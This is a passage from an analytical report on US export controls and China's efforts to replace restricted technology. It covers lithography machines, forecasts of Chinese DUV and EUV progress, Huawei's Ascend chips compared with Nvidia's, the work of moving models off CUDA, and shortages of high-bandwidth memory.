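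None of these studies measured whether Chinese companies replaced the restricted products. In the 2007 case, imports of controlled products stayed well below the comparison firms' level, which could mean that Chinese firms had found domestic replacements or that they were doing without. The small fall in sales suggests that any replacements were incomplete. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the burst of innovation lasted or made firms more productive. A better test would follow the price, performance and sales of domestic versions of each controlled product, as analysts now do for Chinese chipmaking tools.

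### The cost to the supplier's own firms

Export controls can also weaken a chokepoint by reducing the supplier's sales, since a company with less revenue may invest less in staying ahead. Crosignani and colleagues studied American firms whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The American firms' shares fell by an abnormal 2.5 percent, an average loss of $857 million in market value per firm and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment then declined relative to those of similar exporters.

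These firms also dropped Chinese customers that were not under controls, perhaps because they feared the goods would be resold to blacklisted companies. Within three years, they had not found enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the ones they had lost. Foreign companies that supplied the targeted Chinese firms earned more. Some of what American firms lost therefore went to their foreign competitors, which gives other governments a reason not to join the controls.

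Whether the losses slow innovation is less clear. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in capital spending. The Peking University study found less innovation among American suppliers. Cao and colleagues found no overall change in patenting by American firms in the affected fields, but a decline among those that had worked with Chinese inventors.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no harm to innovation among 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. After Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised R&D spending by about 30 percent over two years, and patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the broader chip controls of October 2022, affected companies raised R&D by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent. No executive of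 an affected company told investors that the 2019 restrictions had reduced innovation.

A naive difference-in-differences yields the implausible estimate that the 2022 controls raised R&D by 41 percentage points, a claim CSIS does not make. The controls targeted advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom. They might have spent even more on R&D with full access to China. CSIS also chose companies that belonged to a major chip index in September 2024, which would exclude any that had shrunk too much to qualify.

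The study shows that the leading chip companies could lose Chinese sales without cutting research, at least while demand elsewhere was growing quickly. American suppliers without such growth are more exposed, and a long embargo would probably outlast any boom.

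## Chipmaking machines: China's progress and the forecasts

Chinese companies now make competitive tools for most steps of chip production, but they remain far behind in lithography. The same government and many of the same customers have supported lithography and the other tools, so the contrast helps show which features of a product protect a chokepoint. Analysts have also published unusually detailed forecasts of when this chokepoint will end.

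### How a lithography machine works

A lithography machine is a precise projector. It shines light through a mask, which is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A lens shrinks the image onto a silicon wafer, where a light-sensitive coating called photoresist records it. Other tools then etch the pattern into the wafer and add new material. The process repeats for dozens of layers, and each must line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometers (billionths of a meter).

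In a dense pattern, the narrowest lines that a machine can print in one exposure are about

0.25 × wavelength / NA

wide. NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus on the wafer. The best dry DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an NA of about 0.93. Immersion DUV machines use the same light but put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. EUV machines have an NA of only 0.33, but the wavelength of their light is 13.5 nanometers. In the table, the line widths come from the formula and the chip generations from TrendForce (2025).

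| Machine | Wavelength | Narrowest lines in one exposure | Chip generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 52 nm | 65–130 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 36 nm | 7–45 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 10 nm | 3–16 nm |

A label such as "7 nm" names a generation of chips and no longer matches any measurement on them. The finest wires on TSMC's first 7 nm chips are about 20 nanometers wide, too narrow for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. Immersion machines can make 7 nm chips only through multiple patterning, in which the chipmaker prints every second wire and then prints the others in the gaps. It can add more passes for even finer patterns.

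Extra passes take time and cause defects. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, cites an analyst who expects more alignment errors and lower yields than with EUV. Suppose a chip has 20 fine layers and each pass succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. Then 90 percent of the chips work with one pass per layer, but only 67 percent work with four. Printing those layers with four passes also takes about four times as much machine time.

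### How ASML got there

EUV light is much harder to handle than DUV light because almost everything absorbs it, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes the main parts of ASML's newest model. A laser from Germany's Trumpf produces the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors. A moving stage from the Dutch supplier VDL positions the wafer to within a nanometer, checking and correcting its position 20,000 times a second.

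ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, AI Futures Project, June 2026). ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else. ASML also bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, in 2013, and it owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. A rival therefore cannot buy the parts for an EUV machine on the open market, the way India bought ordinary chips for its supercomputers.

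An American-led consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997, and ASML joined it two years later. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and shipped its first tools to customers in 2006, but TSMC and Samsung did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. In those thirteen years ASML had to make the machines reliable enough to earn money for their owners. TSMC, Intel and Samsung helped by investing in ASML, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director called them "one team."

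ASML is still improving its machines. In February 2026 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026). TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output* (2026) reports that the company expects each machine to process about 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade.

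### What China can still buy

In 2019 American pressure stopped ASML from shipping SMIC an EUV machine, which would have been China's first. The rules on immersion machines came later and were less strict. The Dutch government added the NXT:1970i and 1980i to its controls in September 2024, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. The rules limit which factories may import the 1980i, but some Chinese chipmakers can still get it, and it is good enough for 7 nm chips with multiple patterning.

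China bought heavily while it could, spending 8.9 billion euros on ASML's tools in 2024 and accounting for 41 percent of the company's system sales. By the second quarter of 2026 its share had fallen to 14 percent, but Gerke reports in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that Chinese factories' stockpile of machines should cover several years of expansion.

SMIC uses imported immersion machines to make 7 nm chips, which TSMC began producing in 2018. TSMC is now making 2 nm chips. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips, but the AI Futures Project judged in June 2026 that its yield was not yet commercially viable. The Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that SMIC made for Huawei, was the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

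### China's own machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build DUV machines since 2002. It completed a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has made no significant commercial sales of it. A Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine "still doesn't work properly" after a year in the factory. SMEE's commercial success has mostly been in packaging, where the patterns are much coarser.

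A newer company, Yuliangsheng, moved faster with Huawei's support. By September 2025, SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which could make 28 nm chips. The state-owned Shanghai Aishengna has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and it began producing immersion machines in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

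This was widely described as mass production, but ASML makes about 130 such machines a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Chinese factories already run an estimated 350 immersion machines, so replacing them at 20 a year would take more than 17 years. Aishengna's machine also needs further testing and is far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts warned that making a few machines reveals little about their yield, speed or reliability over thousands of wafers.

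Even with a domestic machine, Chinese chipmakers would still depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese companies' share of the photoresist for immersion machines is below 1 percent, according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Most of this chemical comes from Japan, which could withhold it.

China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers. The machine nearly filled a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. It used restricted components from Nikon and Canon and parts salvaged from old ASML machines. The optics were its weakest point because the team had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable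 to Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source in Shanghai and said that 90 percent of it was Chinese. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) found specifications on the company's website for a source that produces more than 15 watts and runs for over 100 hours, but could not confirm that this was the model on display. ASML's 1,000-watt source is about 67 times as powerful as a 15-watt one. Langdao's staff at the exhibition expected to mass-produce the source in three to five years. Even then, the company would have only one component of a lithography machine. Dan Hutcheson made the same point in TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* (2025) about another Chinese source that news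 reports had called an EUV tool.

Chinese companies and research groups have reasons to announce such prototypes early. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes South Korean specialists who think the announcements may help attract funding, justify past state spending, and persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, recalled the excitement over a Chinese DUV machine a few years earlier and had still not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

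### Why etching tools were easier

China's five largest chip toolmakers increased their combined revenue by 473 percent between 2019 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* credits the Chinese companies Naura and AMEC, along with ACM Research, with world-class tools for deposition, etching and cleaning. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls and is now moving toward factories with mostly Chinese tools. James adds that Chinese toolmakers outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but this is weak evidence of progress because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment.

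China's resources cannot explain this difference, because its government was funding all of these tools. If anything, it has given lithography special attention. The third phase of its national chip fund, which began in 2024 with $48 billion, focuses on the lithography supply chain.

System integration is a better explanation. An etching tool mostly controls gases and electric fields inside a chamber, while a lithography machine combines several very different technologies. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who build the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. Hiring a few experts therefore helps a newcomer less in lithography than in etching.

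Chinese etching firms could also learn from their competitors' machines. According to a Naura engineer, chipmakers gave local toolmakers the settings and data from their foreign tools so the local firms could tune their own. SMIC and CXMT accepted significant yield losses while they tested domestic equipment. Lithography firms have had less of this help. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in the field, writes that ASML's machines produce data that even the chipmakers running them cannot see.

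Some of China's failure in lithography may instead reflect a lack of customers, as with the Chinese airliner engine. American controls cut Chinese factories off from many advanced etching and deposition tools in 2022, but ASML kept selling them immersion machines. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an SMEE machine. This explanation fits immersion DUV better than EUV, because China has never been able to buy EUV machines.

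### A forecast from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones for Chinese chipmaking machines. The first is large-scale commercial use of DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and the second is the same for EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips or better. Prototypes and a few working chips made under controlled conditions don't count. This standard is sensible because China's output of AI chips depends on machines that run reliably in factories.

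Low, Turner and Dean start with a base rate, a simple forecast from past experience that they can then adjust. They calculate it in two ways. The industry method adds the time the global industry needed to develop a technology to the date when China started. The product method finds the ASML machine most like China's best current one, then adds the time ASML needed to get from that machine to the milestone.

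| Machine and method | Past interval | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 1988–2018, from first research tool to 7 nm production | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 1991–2018, from ASML's first DUV tool to 7 nm production | 2011, SMEE's first comparable tool | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 2007–2015, to ASML's first 7 nm-capable machine | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2033 |
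| DUV, product, late | 2007–2018, to 7 nm production | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 1997–2020, from consortium to 5 nm production | 2015, Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | 1997–2020, from consortium to 5 nm production | 2021, serious commercial effort | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 2008–2020, from demonstration tool to 5 nm production | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
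| EUV, product, late | 2006–2020, from demonstration tool to 5 nm production | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

The midpoints for DUV fall around 2035. The midpoints for EUV are 2041 by the industry method and 2038 by the product method, and the forecast uses the late 2030s as its anchor. Low, Turner and Dean say that predicting either milestone in the 2020s requires a strong justification. For EUV, China would have to do in less than five years what took ASML 12 to 14 years.

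They give several reasons why China might beat these dates. China knows which approach works, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin. It can steal designs, hire people who worked on the original machines, and take apart the DUV machines it owns. Its suppliers don't need to see a profit before they invest, because the state will pay. China may also want more than 100 EUV machines a year for AI chips, while ASML's early customers bought only tens a year.

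Better AI could also help, especially with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine and with simulations that replace some physical tests. It can help less with mirrors that take months to make or trials that need thousands of wafers. Researchers at Tsinghua University are trying to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. If they succeed, China would not need the difficult tin-based light source, but it would still need the rest of the machine.

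Other considerations suggest later dates. ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf were already world leaders when its EUV work began, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university research. SMIC is smaller and less experienced than the chipmakers that helped ASML, so it may have more trouble telling whether a defect comes from the lithography machine or another step. Export controls on other advanced tools also make it harder to set up a production line for testing an EUV machine.

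Low, Turner and Dean do not say how many years each consideration would add to or subtract from their forecast, so it remains a base rate with a list of possible adjustments. The considerations also differ in importance. Knowing that tin works saves the years ASML spent on xenon, but it doesn't shorten the thirteen years between ASML's first shipped tools and commercial production, most of which went into making a known design reliable. Having customers who are willing to run imperfect machines is more likely to shorten that stage, and a complete embargo would create such customers.

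### How much can one company's history show?

The product method's result depends heavily on which ASML machine is compared with China's prototype in Shenzhen. Low, Turner and Dean chose ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, because the Shenzhen machine relies on foreign parts and is too crude to compare with ASML's first full prototype of 2010. But Reuters dates ASML's first working EUV prototype to 2001, and that is arguably the better comparison because the Shenzhen machine has never made a chip.

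| Equivalent ASML machine | Years until 5 nm production | Date for China |
|---|---|---|
| First working prototype, 2001 | 19 | 2044 |
| First demonstration tool, 2006 | 14 | 2039 |
| Later demonstration tool, 2008 | 12 | 2037 |
| First full prototype, 2010 | 10 | 2035 |

Reasonable people could therefore apply the same method to the same Chinese machine and disagree by nine years. The match is especially uncertain because outsiders know about the prototype only from a few anonymous sources.

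The agreement between the industry and product methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two methods are not fully independent. Three of the four DUV calculations end with TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, and all four use the experience of ASML and its customers. If that experience is unusual, both methods will be wrong in the same direction.

ASML's DUV timeline is probably unusual, because the eleven years from 2007 to 2018 reflect the industry's schedule as much as the difficulty of the machine. ASML's customers in 2007 had no use for a machine that could make 7 nm chips, since they still had several earlier generations to work through. Chinese chipmakers want such a machine immediately, and SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips with immersion tools. This is a good reason to put the DUV date somewhat earlier than 2035. It doesn't apply to EUV, because chipmakers wanted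 EUV machines years before ASML could deliver them.

ASML succeeded, but Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV and never sold a commercial machine. ASML's history can therefore show how long success takes, but not how likely it is. A full forecast would include some probability that China still has no commercial EUV machine in 2050.

For immersion DUV, the forecast leaves Nikon out because ASML has 98.7 percent of the market. That is a weak reason, since a company's development time can be typical even if it sells few machines. According to @lithos_graphein, Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, yet Nikon cannot get them into advanced factories. If so, building a good machine does not ensure that chipmakers will rely on it. Nikon's experience is a poor guide to whether chipmakers in China will rely on Chinese machines, however, because Nikon's customers were free to choose ASML.

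Other complex machines can enlarge the sample. China's first successful fighter engine took about 23 years, which happens to be the interval that Low, Turner and Dean use for EUV, and its airliner engine is years late. These cases make the late 2030s look plausible for EUV, but they are among the slowest of China's industrial efforts. A forecast based on solar panels or batteries would give a much earlier date.

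The July 2026 news of Aishengna's first machines was an early test of Low, Turner and Dean's forecast, which concerned large-scale use at 7 nm. They had already noted a plan to mass-produce a 28 nm machine in 2027, and they expected it to resemble one that ASML introduced in 2009. Aishengna's machines therefore don't refute the forecast, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, treated them as an embarrassment for a forecast "barely a month old." If the 28 nm machine arrived in 2026 instead, the product method gives 2032 to 2035 for the DUV milestone, one year earlier than before. Even that change may be too large, since Aishengna's machines still need testing.

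### Forecasts that measure different things

Analysts at the bank UBS predicted in September 2026 that China would mass-produce immersion DUV machines in two to five years but was unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The DUV forecast sounds far more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's, but UBS was apparently predicting when China could make immersion machines in quantity, and the press reports do not say that these machines would be good enough for 7 nm chips.

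UBS's analysts judged from patents on light sources and lasers that China was about where ASML had been in 2004. ASML shipped its first immersion machine that year and launched its main immersion line five years later, so two to five years is close to ASML's own pace. At that pace, China would have a 7 nm-capable machine in about 2037 and commercial EUV production in 2041. Taken literally, UBS's starting point implies later dates than the AI Futures Project's, but patents are an uncertain guide to working machines.

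Estimates of how many years China is behind are just as easy to misread, because they can measure different gaps. UBS put China 15 years short of the stage at which ASML mass-produced EUV machines, which would make it 22 years behind ASML in 2026. A senior Zeiss manager, quoted in *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026), put China about 15 years behind the leaders, a gap about seven years smaller than the UBS estimate implies. That would put China where the leaders were in 2011, and at ASML's pace it would reach commercial EUV production around 2034.

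In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. ASML's EUV tools fit the description "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's EUV prediction is compatible with commercial production at almost any time in the 2030s. The Shenzhen prototype may already qualify, except that it has foreign parts. The DUV prediction conflicts with the AI Futures Project's only if Patel meant machines that can make 7 nm chips in volume.

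Forecasting platforms have the same problem. Metaculus, where volunteers submit probabilities, has a question on when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine. A single prototype could satisfy that wording years before any factory used such a machine. Low, Turner and Dean find that the RAND Forecasting Initiative's questions are similarly sensitive to wording. In 2021 CSET asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, which is a much higher standard than a working machine.

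| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Patel | Fully Chinese DUV tools; pre-commercial EUV tools | By 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–2031 |
| UBS | EUV machines | After 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use of DUV machines for 7 nm chips | Mid-2030s |
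| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use of EUV machines for 5 nm chips | Late 2030s |

Most of these predictions could come true together. China could produce a few chips on its EUV prototype in 2030, make dozens of immersion machines a year by then, and still not use EUV commercially until 2038. Reuters described the 2030 target as years earlier than analysts had expected, but those analysts were predicting when China would match the West, not when a prototype would make its first chip. In Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*, Ahn likewise considers a one-off demonstration possible but high-volume manufacturing within ten years unlikely.

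The forecasts differ mainly on immersion DUV in the early 2030s. In a recent article, prominent Chinese academics and industry executives proposed that the five-year plan ending in 2030 aim for trial operation of an entirely Chinese 7 nm production line. Low, Turner and Dean think this would imply large-scale use in the early 2030s, near the early end of their range. @lithos_graphein thinks that by 2030 China will not even have built the immersion machines it cannot import. If Chinese chipmakers used Aishengna's machines on the finest layers of chips they sell, that would settle much of the disagreement and be far better evidence than another prototype.

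### Would a complete ban help China?

The MATCH Act could change the answer. It would ban all sales of immersion machines to China, and by November 2026 it was part of the Senate's defense bill. The Senate version would also stop ASML from servicing the machines already there. Supporters want to act before Chinese machines make the controls irrelevant.

@lithos_graphein thinks the bill would bring that day closer. If ASML had to abandon about 350 machines, worth more than $25 billion, Aishengna could take over their maintenance, study every part and collect the operating data that ASML now keeps to itself. If sales continue, Chinese chipmakers can buy a better machine than any domestic startup can offer. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that a supplier can preserve its power by selling cheaply.

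The argument about customers is stronger than the one about secrets. China can already take apart the machines it owns, and about 100 recent graduates in the Shenzhen project spend nearly all their time doing so. ASML's operating data would help, but @lithos_graphein is anonymous and gives no way to check how much. If ASML stopped supplying parts, some of the 350 machines would probably break down before anyone in China learned to repair them, which would reduce chip production. A ban would therefore make the chokepoint more effective for a few years but probably erode it faster afterwards.

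It would also use up the main bargaining power the Netherlands has left in this market. TNW points out that Dutch export licenses now matter most for immersion machines, which UBS expects China to produce in volume within five years. The EUV lead should last much longer, but ASML has never sold China an EUV machine, so the Dutch government has no supply to cut off.

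## AI chips and the software and memory around them

Unlike EUV machines, American AI chips still reach Chinese companies, which buy some under license, get others through smugglers, and rent time on more in foreign data centers. The United States can therefore still threaten to cut off the supply. The strength of that threat depends on how well Chinese chips can replace American ones. To replace them, China needs fast memory, advanced packaging, links between chips, and software, as well as a fast processor.

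### What a processor needs

An AI chip does its arithmetic on a logic die, which can work only as fast as data reaches it. Chipmakers therefore place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the logic die and connect each stack to it with thousands of tiny wires. Fitting these parts together is called advanced packaging.

A language model has to read its parameters from memory for every word or part of a word it generates. If it reads 100 gigabytes each time, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second can do this 40 times a second, while one with 1.6 terabytes a second can do it only 16 times, however fast its arithmetic is. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with these bandwidths and the same logic die. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, infers that Huawei designed the slower version,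 the 950PR, around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei sells the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes more arithmetic for each byte of data, and saves the scarce HBM for the faster version, the 950DT.

Packaging matters because a single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so chipmakers combine several in one package. Large dies are also more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a factory with a 70 percent yield on phone chips of 137 square millimeters would have a 12 percent yield on dies of 800 square millimeters. Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 square millimeters in the older Ascend 910C to about 400 in the 950. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

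Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle whenever they have to wait for each other's results. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that each can send 0.9 terabytes of data a second, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It already sells a system of 384 chips and planned to ship one of up to 8,192 by the end of 2026. In the larger system, data sent between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to compare its largest system with Nvidia's.

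### Twenty years of CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code and instead use PyTorch, a free programming framework that relies on Nvidia's libraries to run each operation efficiently. Good software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which one program for running AI models produced almost five times as much text as another on the same Nvidia hardware.

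Nvidia's Ian Buck told Computer Weekly that CUDA cost the company billions and made no money for ten years. CUDA now has more than 1,000 specialized libraries. In a speech published as NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said CUDA grows in a cycle in which the hundreds of millions of chips that run it attract developers, whose work attracts more users. An AI company can still switch its own models to another chip if it is willing to do the work, and it does not need others to move with it, as a bank leaving SWIFT would.

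### Moving a model to Ascend

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is called CANN. A developer who wants to move a PyTorch model from Nvidia chips to Ascend goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Scan the code.** The tool in Huawei's *Migration Analysis* lists the functions that Ascend does not support and those whose status is unclear.
2. **Redirect it.** According to Huawei's *Automatic Migration*, the developer adds two lines to load Huawei's software, which sends instructions meant for an Nvidia chip to an Ascend chip instead.
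3. **Repair what this breaks.** The redirection disables one of PyTorch's compilation features and may conflict with other libraries. If the code checks for Nvidia's communication software by name, the developer has to change the name.
4. **Replace missing functions.** The developer can ask Ascend's open-source community for help or write the function in Ascend C, Huawei's low-level programming language.
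5. **Rewrite custom kernels.** A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip. An Nvidia chip can take a huge number of small tasks and distribute them itself. Triton-Ascend's *GPU Triton算子迁移* advises developers to divide the work according to how many physical cores an Ascend chip has.
6. **Check the results.** MindStudio's *msTT Quick Start in PyTorch Scenarios* warns that training may become numerically unstable or fail to converge. Developers have to compare intermediate results with a trusted version to find the cause.
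7. **Tune the speed.** Code that gives the right answers may still run several times slower than it did on Nvidia chips.

The first two steps are easy, but the others can take a lot of work. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes moving two large models to a system of 16 Ascend chips. The move required twelve changes to Huawei's version of the software that runs the models, and several features that increase speed had to stay off because they caused errors. One fault silently corrupted the model's output. Others crashed the system under heavy use, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Both models eventually worked correctly. Yu chose these models because they strain the software, so simpler ones should be easier to move. But every software update can require more repairs and testing, recurring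 work that Yu calls a "portability tax."

AI can now do some of this work, but it struggles with Ascend C. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) finds that language models almost never write a correct Ascend kernel on the first attempt. The programmer has to control every transfer between the chip's main memory and a small buffer, and *AgenticCANN* (2026) notes that models have very little public code to learn this from.

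AI agents do much better when they have an Nvidia version to imitate. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved four training jobs from Nvidia's H100 to the Ascend 910C, where the jobs initially took an average of 2.8 times as long. An agent then studied how Nvidia's software had optimized each job, made similar changes to the Ascend version, and tested the results. After at most eight hours of tuning per job, the jobs took an average of 1.5 times as long as on the H100. The 910C has about 76 percent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, so it would take about 1.3 times as long even if its software were equally good. By this rough measure, the agent removed most of the slowdown caused by software.

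This is the best evidence that CUDA's protection is weakening, but the jobs used at most eight chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Chen and colleagues' method also needs an Nvidia chip to produce the example, and their agent used an OpenAI model. Buck argues that AI-written code is helping CUDA spread, which is probably true. But CUDA protects Nvidia because moving away from it is expensive, and agents reduce that expense even if they also make CUDA easier to use.

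### Worse chips and fewer of them

Software aside, Huawei's Ascend 950DT does only about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The table compares the 950DT with the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip. The performance figures and the Nvidia price come from Epoch AI, and the Huawei price comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

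| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, quadrillion operations a second | 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Price | At least $37,000 | About $40,000 | |
| Arithmetic per dollar | | | 6.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | | | 1.9 times |

Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's 950DT would cost about $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's chip would do only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips would have equal bandwidth per dollar. Reuters' sources described a much higher price after a recent increase of 20 to 50 percent, so Huawei's chips are a worse bargain than Epoch AI's comparison implies, at least while memory is scarce.

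Epoch AI compares total production by converting every chip into the number of H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. These are its median estimates for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average chip, measured in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total computing power, measured in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

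Huawei would produce about 15 percent of Nvidia's computing power if it made as many chips as Nvidia without improving them, and about 25 percent if its chips were as good as Nvidia's but it made no more of them. Quality is therefore the bigger problem, but matching Nvidia on quality or quantity alone would still leave Huawei far behind. Other Chinese companies add little. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing production at about 80 percent, which implies that all Chinese companies together produce about 5 percent as much as Nvidia.

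Judging catch-up by the number of chips is risky. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, to show that even this many would leave it far behind. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000. But the Council's forecast that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 still looks accurate, because Nvidia improved its chips and made more of them.

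The quality gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI expects an Nvidia chip to do about 17.5 times as much arithmetic as a Huawei chip in 2027, and it expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Without EUV machines, SMIC can fit only half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking two logic layers, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the tools needed to bond the layers. But Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced logic layers in 2028.

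### Memory limits production

Chinese factories could probably make many more logic dies than Huawei can use, because Huawei is short of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes with them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted in September 2025 that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting Ascend production by the end of that year. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the HBM market, and Washington restricted exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had by then stockpiled about 13 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up in 2026.

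Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026. Half are 950PRs, which use slower memory. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs that depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei says its new chips use its own HBM designs but has not identified the manufacturer.

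The memory shortage should ease faster than the problem with logic chips. The next table shows how far ahead Nvidia would be if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The forecast assumes that China's main memory maker, CXMT, will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. CXMT already makes ordinary memory chips, so it has less to learn than a Chinese company building its first EUV machine. Even so, an eighteenfold increase in China's HBM production between 2026 and 2030 would give Huawei only 12 to 18 percent of the computing power that Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

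### What smuggling and rented computing reveal

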